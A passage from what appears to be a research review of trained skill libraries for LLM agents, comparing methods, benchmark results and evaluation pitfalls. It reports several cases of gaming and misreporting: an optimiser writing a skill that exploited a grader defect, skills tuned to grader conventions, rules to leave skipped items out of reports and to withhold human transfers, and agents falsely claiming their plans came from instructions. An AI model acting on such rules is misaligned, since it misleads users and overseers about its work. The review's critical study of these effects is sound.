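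With the 4B model, masking removed at most 1.21% of the tokens from training. Masking randomly chosen sentences instead left CoMi on WebShop at 49.4%, so the improvement came from choosing the right sentences to mask. Masking had no significant effect on success in any setting.

The size of the problem depends on what CoMi counts. The main measure includes both explicit claims, such as "the instructions say", and named strategies that appear only in the missing skill, such as "Destination First Policy". Counting only explicit claims, CoMi after dropping the skill was 4.0% and 5.1% on ALFWorld, and 16.8% and 2.8% on WebShop. Masking still reduced this narrower measure by at least 85%.

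Reinforcement learning did not fix the problem either. After 60 GRPO updates, models that had learned from the uncorrected runs still had 69% to 86% of their earlier CoMi rate. The reward depends only on whether the agent completes the task, so the agent is not penalized for a false statement about where its plan came from. People who monitor an agent by reading its reasoning could be misled about why it acted.

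### Training the policy and the skill library together

Other methods update a library of text skills while the model learns and still use it at test time. They differ in which parts training changes and which reward each part receives.

*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train only the solver, the model that carries out the tasks. The solver gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A separate teacher model, OpenAI's o3, writes a library of skills from successful and failed runs, and adds skills for types of task where the agent often fails. On ALFWorld, the library grew from 55 to 100 skills.

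SkillRL solved 89.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO without skills. Xia and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the skills, but SkillRL's solver also starts by imitating demonstrations that o3 wrote, which plain GRPO does not. Without the demonstrations, SkillRL scored 65.2%, below plain GRPO. The gain may come as much from the demonstrations as from the skills, and separating the two would require testing GRPO with equally good demonstrations.

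Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, train one model to search the library, rank the results, solve the task and write a new skill afterwards. Each job has its own reward, and all of them derive from success on the task:

- Solving the task and writing the search query earn 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- Ranking earns more when the order agrees with each skill's running success rate.
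- Writing a skill earns the result of the current attempt minus the best running success rate among the skills that the search found.

If the best skill found has a success rate of 0.7, a successful attempt gives the skill writer a reward of 0.3 and a failed one gives −0.7. The reward is therefore largest for successes on tasks that the library handles badly. It does not measure whether the new skill helps later, because that result is not yet available.

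Skill1 solved 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks. The same system without a library solved 80.9%, so the library and the training around it added 16.6 points. GiGPO, a stronger reinforcement learning method without skills, reached 90.8% in earlier work, 6.7 points below Skill1. Removing the separate rewards for ranking and writing lowered Skill1's score to 90.2%. Each training step took about 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as with GRPO.

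As a model trains, an old skill can stop helping it, or a new skill can conflict with what it has already learned. *ReSkill*, by He, Lin and colleagues (2026), tests for this within GRPO's groups of attempts at the same task. Some attempts use the old version of the skill library and the rest use a proposed new one. As results come in, the version that seems better gets more of the attempts. Every five training steps, the procedure keeps the version with the higher estimated success rate. It uses the same task reward to train the solver and to choose between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not trained, writes the revisions.

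With Qwen3-4B, ReSkill scored 89.8% on ALFWorld and GRPO scored 75.3%. On search questions, ReSkill scored 47.6% and GRPO 44.6%. When He, Lin and colleagues accepted every revision without testing it, the ALFWorld score fell to 62.7%, so an untested library can be worse than none. When Qwen3-4B wrote the revisions instead of Claude, ReSkill still reached 85.0%. The test is not strict, because a revision with no effect would have about an even chance of replacing the old version.

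Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForge*, concentrate on removing old skills. The solver again learns with GRPO from success or failure. Each skill has a fitness, the share of successful attempts among those that used it:

$$f_i = \frac{C_i}{U_i}$$

where $U_i$ is the number of attempts with skill $i$ in the prompt and $C_i$ the number that succeeded. A new skill starts on trial, becomes active after enough uses, and becomes stable if its fitness reaches 0.7. If its fitness falls far enough, it returns to active and can then be retired. A teacher model rewrites skills with middling fitness after seeing recent failures.

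Of the skills retired in earlier training runs, 57.2% had once been stable. Ge and colleagues interpret this as evidence that skills become outdated as the model improves. Fitness measures a skill's usefulness only indirectly, because every skill in the prompt gets the same credit for an attempt. The measure therefore also depends on task difficulty, so a useless skill can score well if it usually appears on easy tasks. SKILL0 measures a skill's effect more directly by comparing performance with and without the skill file, but this needs extra runs. SkillForge improved total success by up to 7.8% (relative) over the strongest competing method.

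*Skill-R1*, by Vishe, Surana and colleagues (2026), trains the writer and leaves the solver frozen, so it also works with models whose weights are private. The writer, Qwen3-4B, produces a skill for one task, and GPT-4o-mini attempts the task several times with it. The writer then sees the results and produces a revised skill. Its advantage for attempt $i$ in round $g$ has two parts:

$$A_{g,i} = (r_{g,i} - \bar{r}_g) + \lambda\,(\bar{r}_g - \bar{r}_{g-1})$$

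The first part compares an attempt with its round's average, $\bar{r}_g$. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, compares that average with the previous round's. All attempts in a round use the same skill, so their first parts add up to zero, as the four advantages do in the mug example. The writer therefore learns only from whether its revision raised the average, apart from the effect of the limit on update size.

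Skill-R1 solved 69 of 165 tasks on GAIA, while a writer trained with ordinary GRPO solved 49. On WebWalker's web navigation tasks, they scored 26 and 22 out of 100. The GRPO writer did not get repeated rounds of revision, so the gap on GAIA reflects both better training and more feedback. An untrained writer given the same rounds as Skill-R1 solved 51 GAIA tasks, which suggests that training added about 18. Because Skill-R1 uses checked answers to earlier attempts at the same task, these gains do not show that its skills would help on other tasks.

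The size of the gain from skills also depends on how well plain reinforcement learning does. The table compares ALFWorld scores, in percent:

| Method | Model | GRPO without skills | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.9 | 87.9 |
| SkillRL | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| ReSkill | Qwen3-4B | 75.3 | 89.8 |
| ReSkill | Qwen3-8B | 81.1 | 92.7 |
| CGSI, then GRPO | Qwen3.5-4B | 92.0 | 96.4 |

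In the last row, Liu, He and colleagues first internalised the skill by fine-tuning with masking, then ran GRPO with no skills. Their plain GRPO run, without that fine-tuning, scored higher than SkillRL, and higher than ReSkill with a model of the same size. The models differ, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better. But it suggests that a gain of 12 to 15 points over a weak baseline may shrink when plain reinforcement learning works well. Fine-tuning first still solved 12 more of the 274 tasks, and the whole process took 5.9 hours of training.

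### Prompt savings, forgetting and updates

Once a skill is trained into the weights, the model doesn't have to search for it, choose between documents or use space in the prompt for it. On ALFWorld, Lu and colleagues measured 380 tokens per step for SKILL0 and 2,210 for SkillRL. About a third of that difference comes from SKILL0's use of images instead of text, because GRPO with text and no skills used 1,020. SkillRL, Skill1, ReSkill and SkillForge also change the model's weights, but they keep the skill library, so they still have to find skills and put them in the prompt.

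The savings have to cover the cost of training. SkillCore used two machines with eight H200 processors each, and producing the training runs costs extra. Editing a document with SkillGrad, by contrast, costs only a few dollars. Like an adapter, an internalised skill works with only one model, so the developer has to retrain it for the next one. Internalisation therefore makes most sense for a stable procedure that an agent uses very often.

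Training can also cause a less visible problem called forgetting, in which training for one purpose weakens an ability the model already had. SkillCore's edited runs contained no calls to general skills, and the models also mostly stopped calling the task-specific skills they still needed. Attempts to load one fell from 50.0% to 13.2% with the 8B model and from 65.4% to 7.0% with the 72B model. Yet scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests general coding ability on real software problems, rose slightly. Since a standard benchmark may not reveal forgetting, developers have to test for the particular abilities they want to keep.

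Adding intact runs restored the calls, just as mixing in general instructions repaired ToolGen's lost abilities. But it also returned calls to the general skills to about their original rate. The recommended SkillCore models therefore had not clearly learned which kind of skill to load and which to do without. A higher share of intact runs increased both kinds of call, so Liu, Ai and colleagues had to trade off restoring the calls they wanted against avoiding calls to the general skills.

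Updating a single skill is also difficult. If a new version of openpyxl calculated formulas, a person could change one line of the spreadsheet document. With an internalised skill, a developer would have to collect new runs, retrain the model and check that its other skills still work, because they share the same weights. The old habit might also persist. Liu, He and colleagues worry that a model which recalls rules from a missing skill could keep following them when its visible instructions conflict with them, although they did not test this.

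ReSkill stores skills as text temporarily. It adds them to a library early in training and later deletes those the model no longer needs, while newer ones stay editable. A developer could likewise keep a procedure as text while it is still changing and train it into the weights once it stops changing.

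## Do trained skills help on tasks they were not trained on?

Unlike an adapter, a skill document can be copied to another model, but copying is only worthwhile if the skill still helps there. Yang and colleagues tested whether it does by trying SkillOpt's trained documents on models, harnesses and benchmarks that were not used in training.

### Moving a skill to a new setting

The table gives test scores in percent for eight of these moves. The last column gives the score of a skill that SkillOpt trained directly in the new setting.

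| Benchmark | Moved from | Moved to | No skill | Human-written skill | Moved skill | Trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 41.8 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| LiveMath | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| LiveMath | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 16.8 | 28.8 | 27.2 |
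| SpreadsheetBench | Codex | Claude Code | 22.1 | 37.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Claude Code | Codex | 27.5 | 50.7 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| LiveMath | Codex | Claude Code | 40.8 | 44.0 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| LiveMath | Claude Code | Codex | 35.2 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 78.4 |

In three further tests, a skill trained on OlympiadBench raised scores on Omni-MATH, another collection of olympiad problems, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. All eleven moved skills therefore led to higher scores than using no skill. The largest gain was 59.7 points, for the spreadsheet skill moved from Codex to Claude Code.

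Yang and colleagues compare the moved skills with no skill and, for the eight moves in the table, with skills trained in the new setting. They do not compare them with human-written skills, although their main results include one for each of these eight settings. The moved skill beat the human-written one in four settings and lost to it in the other four. Both times the spreadsheet skill was moved between harnesses, its results were impressive even against the human-written skill.

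### How much of a training gain survives

A skill should transfer more easily to new tasks of the same kind than to a new model. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested transfer to new tasks for five training methods: SkillOpt, GEPA, EvoSkill, Trace2Skill and SkillGen, which contrasts successful and failed trajectories. It also tested a sixth skill that a model wrote in one go. Every method used the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B), agent and task split. The test tasks stayed hidden until each method had selected its final skill.

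Let $a_q(s)$ be the score in percent with skill $s$ on a set of tasks $q$, and $a_q(\varnothing)$ the score with no skill. The gain on that set, and the measure that Piao and colleagues call retention, are

$$G_q(s) = a_q(s) - a_q(\varnothing), \qquad \text{retention} = G_{\text{test}}(s) - G_{\text{train}}(s)$$

With SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill, the training score rose 25 points, from 42.5% to 67.5%, and the test score rose 12.5 points, from 27.5% to 40.0%. Retention, the test gain minus the training gain, is therefore −12.5 points. Comparing gains instead of raw scores accounts for the test tasks being harder, since the agent with no skill scored 15 points lower on them than on the training tasks. Piao and colleagues call a skill overfit if it helps in training but has negative retention.

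Six methods on six benchmarks produced 36 final skills, of which 21 raised the training score. Of those 21, five kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 skills scored lower on the test tasks than using no skill.

| Benchmark | Raised training score | Kept whole gain | Kept part | Kept none | Test score below no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
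| SpreadsheetBench | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| HealthBench (clinicians' questions) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| RBioBench Clinical (R programs for trial data) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RBioBench Omics (R programs for bioinformatics) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SciVisAgentBench (scientific images) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two edits from one SkillOpt run on the R programming tasks show how overfitting can happen. The optimiser model made both in response to failures on training tasks. In the second round, it added general checks, such as confirming that every required file exists and has the right number of rows and columns. The training score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In the ninth round, it changed a rule so that the agent always created a summary file, whether or not the task required one. The training score rose by 5 points,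 but the test score fell by 5.

The counts make these results look clearer than they are. The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, and the drop after the ninth-round edit was two tasks out of 40. Seven scores on pass-or-fail benchmarks were lower than with no skill, four of them by one task and the other three by three tasks. Three of the 21 skills that raised the training score came from the method that writes a skill once and never revises it. On SpreadsheetBench, that method's skill gained 10 points on the training tasks and 5 on the test tasks. No optimiser had fitted it to the training tasks, so a retention of −5 can arise from chance or from differences between the two sets. Including only skills that raised the training score also tends to lower retention, because it favours skills with lucky training scores.

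The SkillOpt run on the R tasks is also odd. The agent scored 25% on validation with the final skill and 45% with no skill. A gate that starts from no skill should have prevented this drop, so the run may have begun with a poor skill or accepted text without testing it.

### A guide that writes a new skill for each task

Piao and colleagues propose training a guide for writing skills instead of the skills themselves. The guide in their method, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), has six parts, which cover reading the task, choosing tools and sources, writing the procedure, checking the result, finding the cause of a failure, and making one repair. For each new task, a model reads the guide and the task's files, then writes a skill for that task alone. Column and file names go into this temporary skill, which the harness then discards, so these names can't become rules for other tasks.

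Training changes one part of the guide at a time. The procedure runs the old and new guides on the same validation tasks. If $R$ is the set of tasks that the change fixes and $B$ the set that it breaks, the new guide replaces the old one only if

$$|R| - 2|B| > 0$$

A change passes with a score of 1 if it fixes five tasks and breaks two, but fails with a score of 0 if it fixes four and breaks two.

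GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, beating the best existing method by 4.3 to 22.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 47.5% of tasks, while SkillOpt solved 25.0%. But GSO also makes an extra model call for each task, checks the output and may retry once, which the other methods don't do. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show which part of GSO produced the lead. They started from a guide written by people and did not report its score before training. On five of the six benchmarks, GSO also gained more on test tasks than on training tasks. On SciVisAgentBench, its training score fell by 5 points while its test score rose by 11.7. Training alone does not readily explain this pattern. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing a skill for each task and checking the result.

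### Trained skills against a good hand-written one

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, used a more demanding baseline than an agent with no skill. They ran GEPA, SkillOpt and *SkillAdam* from the same starting skill, or seed, which was a general document from a public repository that tells the agent to run a fresh and complete check before it reports that work is finished.

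The tasks were long. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has command-line jobs, τ³-bench has conversations with simulated customers, and AutomationBench has business workflows that involve many records and messages. With two models, this made 18 training runs. Two of them returned the seed unchanged, which left sixteen trained skills. The agent attempted every test task three times with each skill. The table gives the average success rates in percent:

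| Model and benchmark | No skill | Seed | Trained skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 72.2 | 75.9 | 64.8 to 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, τ³-bench | 73.8 | 76.4 | 75.1 to 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AutomationBench | 36.4 | 45.0 | 41.7 to 44.7 |
| GPT-6-Luna, Terminal-Bench | 70.6 | 68.6 | 74.5 (one skill) |
| GPT-6-Luna, τ³-bench | 64.9 | 69.3 | 63.1 to 65.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna, AutomationBench | 27.5 | 37.2 | 41.4 to 43.6 |

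Across all sixteen trained skills, success averaged 0.1 points above the seed, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1.6 points. Only *SkillAdam*'s skill for GPT-6-Luna on AutomationBench beat the seed by more than the seed's own test runs differed from one another, with a lead of 6.4 points. The agent also read 16% more input tokens with the trained skills.

Zhou and colleagues then moved nine skills to the other model or to another benchmark, and only one outscored the seed there, by 1.9 points. The three customer-service skills moved from DeepSeek to GPT-6-Luna scored 3.6 to 6.2 points below the seed, about the same as with no skill. Most of the extra token use remained.

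The study has limits. SkillOpt made one pass through the training tasks instead of its usual four, so its slow update took effect in only one run. That update had seemed important in SkillOpt's own spreadsheet tests. All sixteen skills began from the same seed, and the Terminal-Bench test set had only 18 tasks.

### How picking the best score creates a gain

SkillOpt and GEPA showed validation gains of 3 to 17 points in their training runs with DeepSeek. Gains of this size can come from selection alone, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than the true success rate.

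Suppose an optimiser produces eight candidates that are all identical to the starting skill. The agent attempts 30 validation tasks with each and has a 50% chance of solving any task. A single score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/30} \approx 0.091$, or 9.1 points. If the eight scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean:

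$$0.50 + 1.42 \times 0.091 \approx 0.63$$

The best candidate therefore scores about 63%, a gain of 13 points from skills that changed nothing.

Real tasks produce less noise than coin tosses because an agent solves many of them almost every time and others almost never. The same calculation gives a gain of about 7 points with the range of difficulty that Zhou and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek on τ³-bench. The gain also shrinks as the validation set grows, from about 16 points with 20 tasks to about 5 with 200 in the coin-toss case.

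To find out what selection could have produced in each actual run, Zhou and colleagues use a selection replay:

1. They estimate the chance that the agent solves each validation task, using its results with the seed.
2. They simulate as many candidates as the real run tested, all with those same chances.
3. They apply the optimiser's own acceptance rule and record the gain it would report.
4. They repeat this 100,000 times and count how often the simulated gain is at least as large as the real one.

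For the nine DeepSeek runs, the share was between 25% and 94%, so none of the reported gains is good evidence that an edit helped. This is partly because each SkillOpt and GEPA run happened to measure its gain from the lowest of the seed's two or three validation scores. With a typical starting score, unchanged candidates would have matched the τ³-bench gains only 2% to 17% of the time.

The test results support the same explanation. Across ten skills from SkillOpt and GEPA, the agent newly solved 12.5% of validation tasks and newly failed 2.7%. On the test tasks, it newly solved 8.9% and newly failed 6.9%.

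### Why extra turns cost more than extra text

The 16% rise in input tokens is much more than the added text would require. In the harness that Zhou and colleagues used, every turn (one request to the model) sends the whole conversation again. Let $F$ be the fixed text in each request, including the skill, and $h$ the number of tokens that each turn adds to the conversation. A task with $R$ turns then uses

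$$X = RF + \frac{R(R-1)}{2}\,h$$

input tokens. For example, take 20 turns, 2,000 tokens of fixed text and 1,000 new tokens per turn. The total is 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000 tokens. Making the skill 500 tokens longer adds 10,000 tokens, or about 4%. Adding two turns raises the total to 275,000, an increase of almost 20%, because each extra turn sends the fixed text and everything that came before it.

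In the experiments, a task with 10% more turns used about 14% to 16% more input tokens. About half of the rules that the optimisers added for DeepSeek require the agent to check something again, and none requires it to read less. With DeepSeek's nine skills, extra turns accounted for 73% of the increase in input tokens, and the longer skill text for 21%. Discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in cost, but at typical discounted prices these skills still cost 1.05 to 1.27 times as much to run as the seed.

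### What ten rounds of feedback add

*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines which training rounds and which kinds of feedback produced improvements. The study used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro on five of the benchmarks from the SkillOpt paper. DeepSeek could not read the page images in DocVQA, so the study covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

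For each combination, they ran training three times from the same starting skill. The optimiser model received both successes and failures in the first run, only failures in the second and only successes in the third. Each run had up to ten rounds. In each round, the agent attempted about 40 training tasks, the optimiser model proposed at most four edits, and the agent then attempted the whole validation set. A candidate with an equal or higher score became the current skill, but it became the new best only if its score was higher. They used the validation scores to choose which skill to keep from the three runs.

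Only 55 of the 388 candidates (14%) set a new best validation score with a changed skill. The first four rounds produced 38 of these, and the 221 candidates after that produced 17. Stopping after round four would still have missed six of the eleven trained skills that Liu and colleagues finally selected, which first appeared in rounds six to nine. In the other three combinations, no candidate beat the starting skill.

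All eleven selected skills came from runs in which the optimiser model was given failed trajectories. For nine of them, it was also given successful ones. Candidates based on successes alone set a new best 9% of the time, compared with 16% or 17% for the others. A shortage of successful examples may be part of the reason. On LiveMath, DeepSeek sometimes solved only three of 36 training questions.

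Nine of the eleven selected skills improved the test score. All three models gained between 28.8 and 37.7 points on SpreadsheetBench, and Gemini gained 22.6 points on LiveMath. On SearchQA, scores changed by between −0.4 and 2.3 points. In a wider SearchQA test, seven of eight models improved, most by less than 6 points, although Grok 4.5 gained 15.1.

Some of the smaller changes may be noise. GPT-5.5's trained LiveMath skill gained 5.7 points on validation but lost 6.6 points on the test, which Liu and colleagues describe as a reversal. However, two of the three LiveMath runs returned the starting skill unchanged, and the researchers retested it each time. Its three scores were 49.1%, 40.6% and 43.4%, so the trained skill's 42.5% is within that range. One of the nine gains may also be noise. DeepSeek's LiveMath score rose from 10.4% to 20.8% with the trained skill, but the starting skill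 scored 23.6% when retested. Validation scores varied too. Gemini attempted the 49 OfficeQA validation questions eight times with the same skill and scored between 71% and 84%.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether extra attempts could replace training. They let GPT-5.5 try each task several times with the starting skill and counted the task as solved if any attempt was right. On SearchQA, up to six attempts gave 77.5%, close to the trained skill's 77.9% with one attempt. On SpreadsheetBench, four attempts gave 54.8%, far below the trained skill's 85.8%. The agent therefore learned a procedure from the trained spreadsheet skill that it hardly ever found by chance.

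### Why the studies disagree

The choice of baseline explains more of the conflict than anything else. The table compares gains in test score for GPT-5.5 on the five benchmarks that Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have in common:

| Benchmark | SkillOpt's gain over no skill | SkillOpt's gain over a human-written skill | Gain over the starting skill in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
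| SearchQA | 9.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 38.9 | 7.8 | 35.6 |
| OfficeQA | 39.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| DocVQA | 12.4 | 1.1 | 0 (starting skill kept) |
| LiveMath | 29.3 | 28.5 | −6.6 |
| Average | 25.8 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The gains on OfficeQA, 39.0 and 6.8 points, differ mostly because of how good the agent was before training. SpreadsheetBench fits the same pattern: the starting skill in the later study scored only 50.2%, compared with 72.9% for the human-written skill in the SkillOpt paper, which left more room for improvement.

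Zhou and colleagues' results also depend on the baseline. On AutomationBench, their trained skills beat no skill by 5 to 16 points, which would have counted as a success in the SkillOpt paper. To test the effect of the baseline, they started SkillOpt and GEPA from a seed whose only instruction was "Solve the task." With GPT-6-Luna, the AutomationBench score rose from 25.0% to 43.3% with SkillOpt and to 44.4% with GEPA. Training from the hand-written seed had produced similar scores, 42.8% and 41.4%. Starting from the three-word seed, SkillOpt also reproduced much of the hand-written document, including its rule to read records back before claiming to have finished. On τ³-bench, where the three-word seed already did nearly as well as the hand-written one, training added nothing.

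Piao and colleagues found weak results even when they compared skills with no skill, so a poor baseline can't be the whole explanation. Their optimiser model, which writes the edits, was Qwen3-Coder-480B, whereas Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.5. In SkillOpt's own tests, weaker optimiser models produced smaller gains, so the choice of optimiser may account for some of the difference.

Long tasks are noisier and more expensive, but they do not seem to prevent learning. The gains from the three-word seed came on long workflows. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) also reports large gains over using no skill on the banking conversations in τ³-bench, which can involve many tool calls. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 26 of 93 test attempts with no skill, 43 with SkillOpt's skill and 48 with the skill from *EvoSkill v2*. The 93 attempts were three at each of 31 tasks, so the five-attempt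 difference between the two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

Part of the largest gains comes from following a benchmark's conventions. All three of the selected spreadsheet skills in Liu and colleagues' paper include a rule to calculate values in Python and write the results, because SpreadsheetBench's grader treats an uncalculated formula as an empty cell. On new workbooks, the skills raised scores by 31 to 53 points on tasks that change individual cells, but by only 0.6 to 11.1 points on tasks that change whole sheets. SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill has the same rule, which applies even when the user asks for a formula, so a person who wanted a live formula would get a fixed number. The rule remained useful when Yang and colleagues moved that skill from Codex to Claude Code, because the grader stayed the same.

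On many LiveMath questions, one of the options is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. DeepSeek's trained skill includes a note that this option is often the right one. This advice can raise the score without improving the agent's mathematics, and it would be useless outside this set of questions.

Selecting on a small validation set inflates only the validation score, so it is a poor explanation for the large test gains. It does help explain why reported training gains can vanish on new tasks, as they did for Zhou and colleagues. The number of tasks needed also depends on the size of the improvement. The 39 spreadsheet tasks were enough to detect an improvement of about 40 points, while 200 SearchQA questions were too few to reliably detect one of 2 points.

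Trained skills help most when the agent keeps failing because it lacks a rule that applies to many tasks, and when the starting document doesn't already contain that rule. Once the agent has a good general skill, further training has often produced changes too small to distinguish from chance.

### Deciding which edits to keep

A simple way to reduce false gains is to require an edit to score higher than the current skill on two validation runs. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a gate that accepted any higher score on one run let through 24% to 41% of candidates that were identical to the current skill. Requiring a higher score on a second run as well reduced this to between 6% and 17%, while still accepting 55% to 94% of edits that really solved two more tasks. Requiring a large margin on a single run was less useful. It rejected about 97% of unchanged candidates, but on two of the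 three benchmarks it also rejected about four out of five real improvements. Accepting any higher total across three runs let through 34% to 45% of unchanged candidates, because exact ties became less common.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend penalising an edit for the turns it adds and letting the optimiser model delete or merge rules. In their DeepSeek runs, 58 of 59 edits made the skill longer. The change in the number of turns explained 93% of the variation in the edits' effect on token use, while the change in skill length explained only 10%. A limit on skill length would therefore miss most of the change in token use.

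Huang and colleagues deal with noise in the opposite way, by removing the gate. They point out that in their tests, every rejection by SkillOpt and another optimiser, SkillBoost, depended on two tasks or fewer. Their agent attempts each training task three times, so the evolver, the agent that writes the skills, can tell a repeated failure from an unlucky one. The evolver works in a single session for the whole run, keeps every earlier version and can undo an edit that made things worse. The system then uses the last version.

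On SpreadsheetBench v2, a harder successor to SpreadsheetBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 81 of 312 test attempts with no skill and 126 with the last skill version from EvoSkill v2. The version with the best validation score would have given 111. In five other runs, choosing by validation score would have made almost no difference. This is limited evidence for accepting revisions without validating them, because each run had only two or three updates, and ReSkill did much worse when it accepted every revision untested.

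EvoSkill v2 also had an advantage in the main comparison because its evolver could read the expected workbooks for the training tasks. SkillOpt received the wrong cells with their expected values, and SkillBoost received only the first wrong cell of each failed attempt. When all three optimisers received only pass-or-fail results, EvoSkill v2 succeeded in 105 attempts and SkillOpt in 107. EvoSkill v2's optimiser cost $0.53, compared with $6.65 for SkillOpt's.

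### Keeping the test separate from the optimiser

An optimiser that can run commands could also raise its score without improving the skill, for example by reading the test answers or moving difficult tasks out of the test set. Huang and colleagues prevent this by using separate agents to build the benchmark and improve the skill. The benchmark adaptor turns the user's description and data into a fixed list of training, validation and test tasks before anyone has written a skill. The evolver then works on a machine that receives only the training material and the results of training attempts, so it has no access to the validation and test tasks or the scores on them.

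This separation doesn't prevent overfitting. In the SpreadsheetBench v2 run, the number of training tasks the agent solved on all three attempts rose from 10 to 36 out of 57 after two updates, while the number of validation tasks rose from 5 to 10. Two of the four final skills were written for workbook templates that appear only in the training set. The separation does make such a gap visible, because the evolver cannot change the tasks that reveal it.

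The three controlled studies support further checks on the final result. Piao and colleagues recommend reporting the test gain and retention alongside the training curve. The repeated LiveMath tests show why the unchanged starting skill should be run several times, since a single low score can make any later version look better. The comparison should also include a good hand-written skill as a baseline and the cost of running the agent with each skill. If a product will be used for many kinds of work, the test set also needs tasks with different graders or conventions.

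The grader needs its own check before training starts. The SpreadsheetBench v2 grader compared the values stored beside formulas without recalculating them. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 found this and wrote a skill that told the agent to repair a formula's text but never to recalculate the workbook, so the agent could pass while leaving old values in the file. Hiding the test tasks would not have exposed the defect, because it affected every set. Huang and colleagues now have the user supply the grader, and for this benchmark they changed it to recalculate every formula before comparing results.

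## What can people learn by reading a trained skill?

EvoSkill v2's rule against recalculating workbooks was in plain English, so anyone who opened the skill could see it and ask what it was for. In an adapter, the same habit would be encoded somewhere among millions of numbers. But people who can read a rule still need evidence of whether the agent follows it, and separate evidence of whether following it improves the results.

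### What SkillOpt's rules contain

SkillOpt's final skills for GPT-5.5 all have fewer than 2,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues argue that someone who knows the field can read, check and edit a document of that size in minutes, though they report no test of this with human readers. They quote one rule from each of the six skills. The table paraphrases these rules, and its last column is an interpretation of which feature of the benchmark each rule fits.

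| Benchmark | Rule | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Work out what kind of answer the clue wants, then give the shortest standard name | The grader compares the answer with a reference |
| SpreadsheetBench | Inspect the workbook, then write calculated values across the whole target range | The grader reads stored cell values |
| OfficeQA | Rely on the supplied page text, fix the table, date and unit, and output only the rounded number | The benchmark supplies the pages and expects a bare number |
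| DocVQA | Match the question to the exact row, header or field, then copy only that text | The grader compares the answer with a reference |
| LiveMath | Rank the options by strength and prefer a justified stronger result to a weaker true one | The questions ask for the strongest statement |
| ALFWorld | Track visited and unvisited places, and return to the destination only with the object in hand | An attempt ends after 50 steps |

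Most of these rules combine good general practice with a convention of the test. Inspecting a workbook before changing it is useful anywhere, but writing fixed values mainly helps with grading. The quoted rule to write values "instead of relying on Excel recalculation" does not mention the grader, so a reviewer has to know how the benchmark works to see why the rule is there.

The LiveMath rule is reasonable when a question asks for the strongest true statement. It is risky if the agent can't tell whether the stronger option is justified, because it may choose whichever theorem sounds most impressive. The single update that added this rule made the skill only 225 tokens longer, so a mathematician could check all of it.

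A SkillOpt skill for household tasks has a similar problem. It has a rule to take the action that completes the next step as soon as it becomes available, instead of examining, closing or checking things again. ALFWorld scores only whether the agent finishes the task, so leaving a fridge open doesn't lower the score, though it would matter in a real kitchen.

Two skills that Zhou and colleagues trained with GEPA contain rules that a company might want to reverse. Under the customer-service skill, the agent should not transfer customers merely because they ask for a human, as long as it can still resolve the issue within policy. Under the skill for business workflows, it should report completed actions and leave out any items it skipped or rejected. These rules may fit how the benchmarks are graded, but a manager could reasonably want customers to reach a person and reports to include what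 the agent skipped. Someone who reads the file can find and change such rules before the agent starts serving customers.

SkillOpt also keeps a record of the edits it applied or skipped at each step, so a reviewer can see when a line entered the skill. The record can't show whether that line helped, because the validation gate scores all the edits in an update together.

### Do agents follow what is written?

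Agents often don't open the skill. *OpenSkillEval*, a benchmark from 2026, sampled 100 tasks per agent and found that agents explicitly read the SKILL.md file in only about 48% of cases. Whether they open it depends heavily on the short description they see first. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek had to load skills without being told to. It never loaded SkillOpt's customer-service skill in 75 attempts, but it loaded GEPA's in 60 of 75. GEPA had rewritten the description, while SkillOpt had kept the one from the starting skill. A reviewer who reads only the body of a skill could approve rules that the agent never sees.

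Agents that load a skill may still not follow it. *Skill-Use* (2026) separately scores whether an agent recognises that a skill applies, follows the procedure, and avoids forbidden actions. Some models recognised a skill but did not follow its steps, while others could follow the steps but failed to load the skill.

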